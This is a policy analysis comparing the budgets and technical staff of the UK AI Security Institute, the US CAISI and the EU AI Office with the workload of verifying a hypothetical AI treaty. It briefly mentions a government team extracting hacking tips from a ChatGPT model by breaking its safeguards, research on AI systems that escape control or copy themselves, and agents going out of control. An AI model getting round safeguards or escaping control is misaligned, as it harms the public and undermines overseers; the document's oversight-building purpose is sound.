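# Staff and budgets of national AI safety bodies compared with the work of verifying an AI treaty

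## What would a national AI treaty authority do, and how can its staffing be measured?

A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would bind states, but most of the activity it limits happens in private companies and their data centres. Each member state would need a domestic office to collect information from those companies, check it, and deal with the treaty's inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls such an office a national authority. No country has one for an AI treaty with inspections, because no such treaty is in force.

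Several governments run national AI safety bodies, meaning units that test or supervise advanced AI, with or without legal powers. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office, and several Asian states also have institutes. (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* uses a newer name for the US body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) A state that joined an AI treaty would probably turn to such a body for experts. Whether the body had enough of them would depend on how many people the checks required, which depends on the treaty's terms.

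### The agreements that exist

The nearest thing to a binding AI treaty is a framework convention that the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's treaty database, in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. It records one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention therefore needs four more, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an analysis from September, attributes the delay partly to the ordinary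 slowness of parliaments and ministries. It also attributes it to politics, because entry into force would establish a conference of the convention's parties (all those that have ratified it, including any outside the Council of Europe), which could over time decide what the convention's broad wording requires of them.

The convention would not provide inspectors even once it is in force. Each party would submit a report within two years and periodically after that, and would name at least one domestic oversight body with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". Each state would decide how many staff that requires. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, so it largely does not apply to a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time) during training.

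The United States and China have fewer written commitments. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents. They also plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. None of these steps provides for inspections. The two presidents later reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but it appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any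 form of globalist regulation" of the technology. However, more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

Even the modest incident channel requires a government to know about incidents before it can pass them on, and a national authority exists to collect that information. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. In China the state has ample power over its technology firms, but that power is split among several ministries and commissions, and many of the strongest technical experts work at research institutes that have no right to demand access to a company's models.

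### What national authorities do under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a good example because it also covers private industry. Its international inspectors, who check what states declare, work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. According to the OPCW, every member state must name a national authority as its point of contact and pass laws that bind its own companies.

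The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority, which is part of the energy department, collects data on certain toxic chemicals from companies and universities, declares it to the OPCW, licenses the use of the most toxic substances and reviews some exports. Under India's bill to implement the convention, in the copy held by Indian Kanoon, the national authority checks declarations for accuracy, consistency and completeness, and negotiates the agreements that govern inspections at particular facilities.

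The national authority also escorts international inspectors. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for firms from the UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority, describes the procedure in detail. The OPCW picks a site using an algorithm that weighs the site's risk and the date of its last inspection. It gives at least 48 hours' notice for a plant handling chemicals in the convention's middle risk class. The authority telephones the company at once, meets the inspectors at the airport, checks their equipment against an approved list and travels with them to the plant. It stays for the whole inspection to help, to protect the company's trade secrets and to keep the inspectors within the limits of the convention. There are usually two to four inspectors, and the British escort is usually three people: two officials and a technical adviser from the defence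 laboratory at Porton Down.

Escorting inspectors takes little work per site. An inspection of such a plant may last up to 96 hours, with up to 24 more for the report, so three escorts spend at most about 15 person-days on it. In British experience, inspectors visit such a plant only every three or four years. The load is light enough that, according to the OPCW, one or two people in an existing ministry can serve as the whole authority in a country with little chemical industry. Countries with large industries or weapons stocks to destroy may need a standalone agency.

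A headcount of the authority alone would miss the Porton Down adviser, who does the authority's work but is on another organisation's staff list. A headcount would likewise understate the staff working for an AI authority that borrowed engineers from a safety institute or an intelligence service.

### The tasks of an AI authority

An AI authority would take over the registering and escorting, and would add technical work that chemistry officials never had to do.

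A national AI treaty authority would begin by setting up a register of developers and data centres. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an illustrative text whose drafters say they are not policymakers, each state would list every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The list would give location, quantity and serial numbers where available. It would be due within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated at least every 90 days. The state would also give 14 days' notice before any planned transfer of AI chips and report medium-sized training runs (between 10²² and 10²⁴ computing operations) before they start. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the register would include universities and mid-sized firms as well as well-known AI laboratories. The drafters call their numbers guesses, and a higher threshold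 would make the list much shorter.

Auditing models is the task with no real counterpart in chemical inspection. A model audit is an outside check of a model and its developer, ranging from reading documents and benchmark results to having experts try to draw out dangerous abilities. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present. Audit methods also go out of date. The paper estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the chemical protocols of 1997 still largely hold.

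Compute verification means checking how many AI chips exist, where they are and what their owners use them for. Counting chips against a register is close to ordinary stock-taking, but finding out what they are doing is much harder because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The authority would also investigate incidents, which requires staff who can read a developer's logs and reconstruct what a system did. It would host the treaty's inspectors much as the British escorts do.

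How much of this work a state must do depends on the treaty. Three hypothetical designs cover the range. A LIGHT treaty requires only declarations and liaison. A MIDDLE treaty also requires an audit of each frontier model. A HEAVY treaty requires all of these, plus continuous checks at large data centres.

| Task | LIGHT | MIDDLE | HEAVY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register developers and data centres, check and forward declarations | yes | yes | yes |
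| Incidents | pass on firms' reports | investigate | investigate |
| Audit each frontier model | no | yes | yes |
| Check chips | on paper | on paper | on site, continuously |
| Host inspectors | occasional visits | visits for audits | permanent presence |

The Council of Europe's convention, with its periodic reports, would fall short even of LIGHT. The draft treaty is closest to HEAVY, but HEAVY assumes that companies keep building frontier models under supervision. The draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations unless its international agency grants an exemption, so there would be few new frontier models to audit.

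### Who does the checking

The three designs specify how much work must be done but not who does it, which can matter as much for a state's staffing as the amount of work.

Under the draft treaty, the international agency monitors the chips using resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared computations. The state keeps the register and runs a domestic agency that mainly polices banned research. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions an alternative in which an international body certifies national licensing agencies. States would then do most of the work, and the international staff could stay small.

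States can also inspect one another. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorted 99 verification mechanisms from past arms control agreements by who carried them out. In agreements between two states, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 58 of 61 cases. In multilateral agreements, the parties carried out 53 per cent of the mechanisms, bodies created by the treaty 26 per cent, and existing outside bodies 21 per cent. The study was a short research sprint, only 38 of the mechanisms are multilateral, and the agreements date from 1959 to 2015, so the results show what has been usual in arms control and don't prove anything about AI. Still, if the first AI treaty with inspections were between the United States and China alone, each side would probably need inspectors to send abroad as well as escorts for the visitors at home.

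The number of staff a state needs for the same checks depends on who carries them out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state has ten large data centres and a HEAVY treaty requires one inspector on duty at each, day and night. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 of them, so each post takes a little over five people and ten posts take about 52. If an international inspectorate fills the posts, the state might need only one weekday escort per site, or ten people. If the national authority fills them, it needs all 52. If two states with ten sites each inspect one another, each needs 52 inspectors abroad and ten escorts at home, or 62 people.

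Inspection visits would take far less staff time than a permanent post at every site, even if the inspections ran around the clock. The draft treaty would allow up to 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) in a country each year. At the British rate of 15 person-days of escorting per inspection, 20 inspections would take 300 person-days, which is less than two full-time jobs. Round-the-clock inspections would take more.

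Staff and equipment can partly substitute for each other. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. Harack, Trager and colleagues think in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, for instance by installing purpose-built verification hardware and setting up a data centre that both sides trust. If they are right, a HEAVY treaty would need the most inspectors at its start and fewer as the hardware arrived. Nobody has run such a scheme, so any estimate of how many fewer is a guess.

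### How to compare one body with another

Setting a workload against the staff of a real organisation requires figures that mean the same thing, and published figures often do not.

Staff numbers are given as headcount, which is the number of people on staff, or as full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two half-time employees make one FTE, and a person-month is one FTE for one month. Workload estimates are in FTE, so only staff figures in FTE can be compared with them directly. The comparison also depends on how many of the staff are technical, meaning employees who build, run or judge tests of models, software or hardware. Every authority also needs lawyers, diplomats and press officers, but they cannot audit a model. Each body decides for itself whom to count as technical, and some may include a policy analyst with a physics degree while others would not.

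Governments often announce funding as a total for several years. That total has to be divided by the number of years before it can be compared with an annual budget, even though actual spending is rarely so even. Grants can also make a budget misleading. A body that passes half its budget on to universities may be buying excellent research, but that money doesn't pay for the body's own inspectors. Sums also differ in legal status. An appropriation is money that a legislature has granted for a year, a budget request is what the government has asked for, and an authorisation permits spending without providing the cash.

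Take two imaginary bodies. Body A announces €120 million and 150 staff, Body B €25 million and 70 staff.

| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced money | €120 million | €25 million |
| What it covers | four years, already granted | next year, requested |
| Granted per year | €30 million | €20 million |
| Of which grants passed on to others | €12 million | none |
| Left for the body's own work, per year | €18 million | €20 million |
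| Announced staff (headcount) | 150 | 70 |
| All staff in FTE | 120 | 66 |
| Technical staff in FTE | 50 | 48 |

According to the announcements, A has nearly five times as much money as B and more than twice as many people. When both are counted the same way, B has slightly more to spend on its own work, and A has only two more staff who could carry out an audit. A treaty negotiator who relied on the announcements would wrongly expect A to handle more than twice as many audits as B.

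## What money and technical staff do the British and American bodies have?

The UK AI Security Institute has at least five times the annual budget of CAISI, its American counterpart. It probably also has more than twice as many technical staff, although the staff figures are much less certain than the budget figures. Both governments made plans in 2026 to spend more, but it is not yet clear how much either body will receive per year.

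### The British institute's budget

The British government initially committed £100 million in 2023. Yearly figures are clearer from the financial year 2025/26 (April 2025 to March 2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated the institute £66 million for that year and £60 million for each of the next four years, through 2029/30.

The four later years add up to £240 million, and the government used this total in its announcements. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of a £2 billion AI plan, and DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed it beside much larger sums for the national weather service and the national academies. The yearly allocation falls by £6 million, or 9 per cent, before inflation. According to a footnote to DSIT's plans, the funding reflects activity "to maintain current operations".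 DSIT describes its figures as a guide and may move money between years or take it away from programmes that underspend, so the institute may spend more or less than its allocation.

The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, which matches 2025/26 but is £6 million more than the allocation for each later year. A New York Times report from May 2026, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), put government backing for the institute at £360 million. This must be a total over several years. The allocations from 2025/26 to 2029/30 come to £306 million, and the remaining £54 million may be what the institute spent before 2025/26, but that is a guess.

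In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget. HM Treasury gave a period for some other items, such as £23 million over three years for a new AI Economics Institute, but not for this one. If the £120 million covers the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it would raise the institute's budget by £40 million a year, to £100 million. If it also covers 2026/27, it would raise the budget by £30 million a year, to £90 million, which is still far more than the institute had in 2025/26.

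The institute says it has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside researchers, but again doesn't say what period this covers. One of its schemes has £5 million to award in grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. If the institute paid out £15 million in a single year, it would have £51 million of its £66 million left for its own work, or £61 million each year if it spread the grants evenly over three years. Grants therefore make less difference here than for the imaginary Body A, which passed on 40 per cent of its budget.

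### The institute's staff

The institute reports "100+ technical staff" on its website. The page is undated, but it names Adam Beaumont as interim director. A letter from Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, shows that Henry de Zoete was director by 7 September 2026 (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*), so the count is probably from before September.

The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's own count of its technical staff, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have rounded, or it may have mistaken the technical count for the total. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, found roughly one support employee for every six to ten technical ones in comparable organisations, including the British institute. At that ratio, 100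 technical staff would have 10 to 17 support staff, and this may not include the policy team. A total of 120 or more is therefore more likely than 100.

It is also unclear whom the institute counts as technical. In August 2026 it was hiring a manager to plan projects for its cyber team (AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, 2026). Applicants did not need to be machine learning researchers, but the job carried a "technical allowance" on top of the civil service salary. Such a manager would be useful to a treaty authority but could not carry out an audit alone. According to the advert, some people also join on secondment, meaning another employer lends them for a time. If the 100 include secondees or part-time staff, the number in FTE is lower.

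Technical salaries take up a small part of the budget. The advert's top salary is £145,000, plus an employer pension contribution of almost £22,000. If all 100 technical staff earned that much, they would cost about £17 million before payroll taxes, or roughly a quarter of the £66 million. The rest has to cover other staff, outside contracts, grants and equipment. It may not have to cover all of the computing power, because the institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

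The budget is about £660,000 per technical employee, four times the maximum pay and pension for one of them. If this ratio held, a budget of £90 million to £100 million would support about 135 to 150 technical staff. The institute could hire more people and spend less on other things if enough experts would work for a fraction of what AI companies pay.

### What the institute does with them

The institute tests models before and after release, advises ministers and allied governments, and does its own research. It lists seven examples of its research areas:

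- whether AI can help with cyberattacks
- whether safeguards against misuse work
- whether systems behave as their makers intend
- how people could control systems that do not
- whether AI can do AI research or copy itself without help
- how AI could influence people
- how society can become more resilient

An even split of 100 technical staff would put only about 14 on each area, though the real split is surely uneven. Auditors for a treaty would come mostly from the teams that work on cyberattacks, safeguards and autonomy. If the government moved them to treaty work, it would have to replace them or do less of their current work.

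The cyber and autonomy team, for example, builds simulated computer networks and hacking puzzles to test models before release. It also compares freely downloadable models with the best commercial ones. In one simulation, a model must complete a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Another team tries to break through the safeguards of commercial chatbots. In spring 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to the New York Times.

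The institute can also work fast. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because the model was good at finding security flaws. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement. In October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

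These accounts show what the institute can do with one model, but a treaty planner would need to know how many models it can test in a year. A count of its published reports would be too low, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was also vague in March 2026, when he told Parliament that the institute's tests had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

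The institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on companies to give it access. It says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods but not the details of training. Under a MIDDLE or HEAVY treaty, auditors might have to check what a company declared about its training. If the New York Times is right, the British staff have had little practice at that.

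Britain is also building capacity outside the institute. The October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that act on their own) go out of control. It also included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weak points in the country's computer systems. A MIDDLE treaty authority's tasks include investigating incidents, which the new unit might do in Britain. If so, any count of the staff available for treaty work would have to include both the institute and the unit.

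### CAISI's money

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a stronger focus on national security.

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, put NIST's funding for AI research and measurement at $55 million, so CAISI's share was less than a fifth.

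CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, and IFP divides it evenly between the two years to arrive at a budget of about $15 million a year. The loan predates CAISI's current name and has a somewhat narrower purpose, but it covers testing models and their safeguards. Once the loan ran out, CAISI would have little more than its appropriation unless Congress granted more.

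In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the White House requests $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million over a base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives a figure of $28 million. The difference seems to be an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing, this adjustment applies to all of NIST's AI work, so $27 million is the better figure for CAISI alone.

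The administration made this request while proposing to cut NIST's total budget by more than half, from $1,847 million to $854 million. Much of the cut is money for local projects that Congress had added for one year, but NIST's quantum research would also lose about a third of its funding. CAISI would grow while NIST as a whole shrank, and it could not easily borrow staff or equipment from other parts of the agency.

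A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte (H.R. 9363) would establish CAISI in law and provide $20 million a year, which is less than the White House requested. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. During the committee's debate, Obernolte proposed raising the amount to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. At a hearing in July, he repeated that the true figure would be "closer to $100 million a year". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more resources but did not name a sum.

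The $20 million would only be authorised, so Congress would still have to appropriate it. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give NIST $1.3 billion, far more than the White House requested. The committee's summary has no separate line for CAISI, and most of the extra money would go to other things. According to Gates and Szakal, the House would restore a programme for small manufacturers and add local projects, while the laboratories would get $725 million, $4 million less than requested. In mid-June the House and the Senate still had to agree on a common version, so the $27 million was still only a request.

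### CAISI's staff and output

NIST counts 93 positions, or 82 full-time equivalents, for all its AI work in fiscal 2026. CAISI's staff are only part of that total, and NIST's budget document does not list them separately.

CAISI probably has between 17 and 43 people, based on two rough estimates. Its base funding of $11 million is 19 per cent of NIST's AI money, and the same share of the staff would be about 17 FTE. IFP estimates that one technical post costs about $350,000 a year in all, so $10 million would pay for 29 posts and $15 million for 43, if CAISI spends nothing on outside contracts or computing power. The number could be higher if other agencies have lent it staff, or lower if it spends heavily on computing.

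The budget request is more exact about new staff, listing 34 posts by job title. Five are for managers, an analyst and administrative support, and the other 29 are technical in a broad sense. These include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers and two specialists in cyberattacks. NIST expects the posts to be vacant for a quarter of the first year on average, so it counts them as 25 FTE for fiscal 2027. If CAISI has between 17 and 43 people now, the 34 posts would increase its staff by between 80 and 200 per cent.

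NIST also states in advance how many evaluations it expects from a given number of staff, which governments rarely do. With the increase, CAISI would publish 8 reports on tests of frontier models in 2027, rising to 12 a year from 2029. Without it, CAISI would publish 4 in 2027 and 5 a year from 2029. By 2029, the 34 extra posts should therefore yield seven extra reports a year, or about one for every five posts. This is a crude measure of the work in one evaluation, because the same people would also do research and assess AI progress abroad.

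CAISI's place in the government may also be changing. On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force will first write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. Clayton has 120 days to complete it, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, so it should appear around the beginning of February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns of AI incidents.

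These are coordination and review tasks, and the Force would still need someone else to test models. CNA has reported that testing agency officials are to move to the White House. If many technical staff go with them, NIST's figures will no longer show how many people test models for the US government. The effect on CAISI's budget and staff positions is not yet clear.

### What a larger CAISI would cost

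IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI would need. It worked out the staff required for each task that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives CAISI, then checked the results against evaluation organisations such as the British institute. A "limited" CAISI, costing $26 million a year, would run basic tests for the most serious risks and have little time for industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" CAISI could carry out all its tasks for $84 million a year.

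IFP estimates that each post costs about $350,000. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and administration, a ratio taken from NIST's accounts. Using the same salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

IFP divides the work of the equipped version into four parts, which together cost $52 million. If that sum covers only staff, as IFP's description suggests, it would pay for about 150 posts.

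| Part of the work | Cost per year | Posts at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Follow the field and run tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | about 150 |

IFP then adds support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing power. The table below applies IFP's percentages in order for two cases, one support employee for every ten other employees and one for every six.

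| Item | One in ten | One in six |
|---|---|---|
| Four parts of the work | $52.0 million | $52.0 million |
| Support staff | $5.2 million | $8.7 million |
| Overhead, 10 per cent of the above | $5.7 million | $6.1 million |
| Contracts and grants, 10 per cent of staff and overhead | $6.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Computing power, 8 per cent of staff and overhead | $5.0 million | $5.3 million |
| Total | about $74 million | about $79 million |

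The two totals fall 6 to 12 per cent short of IFP's figure of "up to $84M". IFP's full calculation may include more support staff than these ratios imply. The gap is small for an estimate of this kind, but the figure of 150 posts is an approximation and not IFP's own headcount.

IFP's figure of $350,000 per post rises to about $454,000 once overhead, contracts and computing are included. In NIST's budget request, the White House asked for $16 million for 34 posts, or about $472,000 each. The two figures were calculated for different purposes but are within 4 per cent of each other. The gap would be wider if NIST's figure did not assume that the posts are partly empty in the first year, so IFP's figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

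The number of posts is less certain than their cost. IFP assumes that tests, once built, can run "for many years" before they need major updates, so the engineers who build them can later move to other work. If AI capabilities change as quickly as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, CAISI would have to keep most of its 70 test and standards developers permanently at work on new ones. IFP's other assumptions also tend to keep the number down. It expects the energy and homeland security departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and it leaves most general capability testing to industry. Some of the people needed would then be on other organisations' staff, like the chemical weapons adviser from Porton Down.

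IFP also wants Congress to spend more, and it co-signed the letter by Americans for Responsible Innovation, so there is reason to check its figures. The comparison with NIST's request supports its cost per post. Its comparison with Britain is also sound. At the exchange rate the New York Times used, about $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's £66 million is $88 million, close to the budget of an equipped CAISI.

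If Congress doesn't provide the money, IFP suggests that NIST could shift it from other laboratories, use a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, or borrow staff from other agencies. Raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $84 million only by shifting money from other laboratories would take a tenth of the $729 million requested for NIST's laboratories in fiscal 2027. IFP considers the smaller stopgaps, such as borrowed staff, insufficient even for a limited CAISI.

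None of this money would pay for treaty verification, because IFP costed the tasks of a domestic centre, which do not include registering data centres, counting chips, checking a company's declarations or escorting foreign inspectors. The two parts that cover testing, which make up about 110 of the 150 posts, overlap most with the work of a treaty authority. Their staff could audit models under a MIDDLE treaty, but only in the time left over from their domestic work. An equipped CAISI would therefore be a good place to recruit treaty auditors, but the United States would still have to pay for most of the treaty work separately.

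### The two bodies side by side

The table lists granted and requested money separately. The dollar figures for Britain use the same exchange rate as above, and the staff figure for CAISI is an estimate based on its budget.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | £66 million ($88 million) in 2025/26; £60 million ($80 million) in 2026/27, before any share of the new £120 million | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan |
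| Requested | – | $27 million for fiscal 2027 |
| All staff | "roughly 100" in May 2026; probably 120 or more | perhaps 17 to 43 in fiscal 2026 |
| Technical staff | "100+", probably before September 2026 | unknown; 29 of the 34 requested posts are technical |
| Sources | DSIT, HM Treasury, AI Security Institute, The Star | NIST, FedScoop, IFP |
| Unknown | years covered by the £120 million; total staff in FTE; grants paid per year; models tested per year | actual headcount; final appropriation for fiscal 2027; effect of the Super Intelligence Force |

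## What money and technical staff does the EU AI Office have?

The European Commission's AI Office has about 145 staff, about 40 of whom work in the unit that tests advanced models. It probably has between 20 and 40 technical staff for this work, which is about as many people as CAISI has in total and less than half of the British institute's technical staff. Unlike those two bodies, the Office has legal powers over AI companies, and using those powers already takes up much of its experts' time.

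The Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department. It enforces large parts of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024.

### Which staff to count

In mid-2026 Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU could enforce its rules on them. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen wrote in reply that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI Safety unit, and that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

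Later figures for the unit are slightly lower. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in late July a Commission official counted 38 people in the unit, 34 more in the regulation and compliance unit, and 145 in the whole Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives 37. Some people may have left between the counts, or the Commission may have counted borrowed staff differently.

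The other 73 people mostly do work that a treaty authority would not need. According to EUbusiness, one unit funds research, another promotes the use of AI through innovation hubs, and a third supports projects such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. A fourth unit covers health and life sciences.

The compliance unit's staff help investigate companies, and they could check declarations under a LIGHT treaty. Testing models is mainly the safety unit's job, so the safety unit is the one to compare with the British and American bodies.

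"Most" of 38 people means at least 20. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission hired 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in 2024. That is consistent with "most" of 38, though some of the 27 may have left or may work in other units. Transformer also reports that the British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, so the New York Times's total of roughly 100 probably included only technical staff.

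### Two years to reach the first target

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year after the launch it had "more than 100 experts", according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it had 145, so it reached the staffing announced for its launch about two years late and was still about 15 people short of the 2025 plan.

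The European Commission now wants to add about 40 contract staff during 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance units. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but does not give a number for each. An even split across the four roles would mean ten technology specialists, while 20 posts would be technical if half of the total were.

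The call uses the term "technology specialist" broadly, to include social scientists, project managers and forecasters as well as people who can test models or attack their safeguards. It also covers specialists in AI chips, data centres and the hardware supply chain, whose knowledge would be needed for compute verification.

These posts have not yet added anyone to the staff. Applications closed on 8 September 2026, the jobs are for 2027, and the Commission may still cancel the recruitment if the budget falls short. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU "is now expanding" the Office by 38 people, but according to Soares this increase was a proposal that depended on the 2027 budget. The Council of the European Union, which negotiates that budget with Parliament, expects "stable staffing levels" across the EU institutions. This makes growth less certain, although the Commission could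 still move posts from other departments.

If all 38 new staff arrive and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have 110 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 in the two units.

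### Money for staff and outside evaluations

The Office started with €46.5 million, according to figures from the Center for Future Generations that Transformer cites. The British institute's initial £100 million was more than twice as much. It is unclear how many years the €46.5 million was meant to cover, so it may not be an annual budget.

The Office seems to have no public budget line of its own. Its salaries probably come at least partly from the Commission's general administrative budget. Its job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. At those rates, salaries would total roughly $8 million to $17 million a year for all 145 staff, including $2 million to $4.6 million for the 38 in the safety unit. Pensions, allowances, offices and computing power would add to these totals, and senior officials may earn more than the adverts offered.

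The Commission also buys evaluation work from outside contractors. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. The July 2025 notice gives an estimated value of €9.33 million (*ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, 2025, copy at licitatia.ro), so the total may have risen slightly before publication. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The table divides the €9.08 million by lot. The signed contracts may be for different sums.

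| Lot | Planned value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI and partners |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million | unknown |
| Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million | unknown |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
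| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | unknown |

Contractors for the five lots on particular risks hold workshops with the Office on how harm could happen, brief it on new models and incidents, and build tests that only the Commission may use. The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, also provides for complex evaluations on request, including red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

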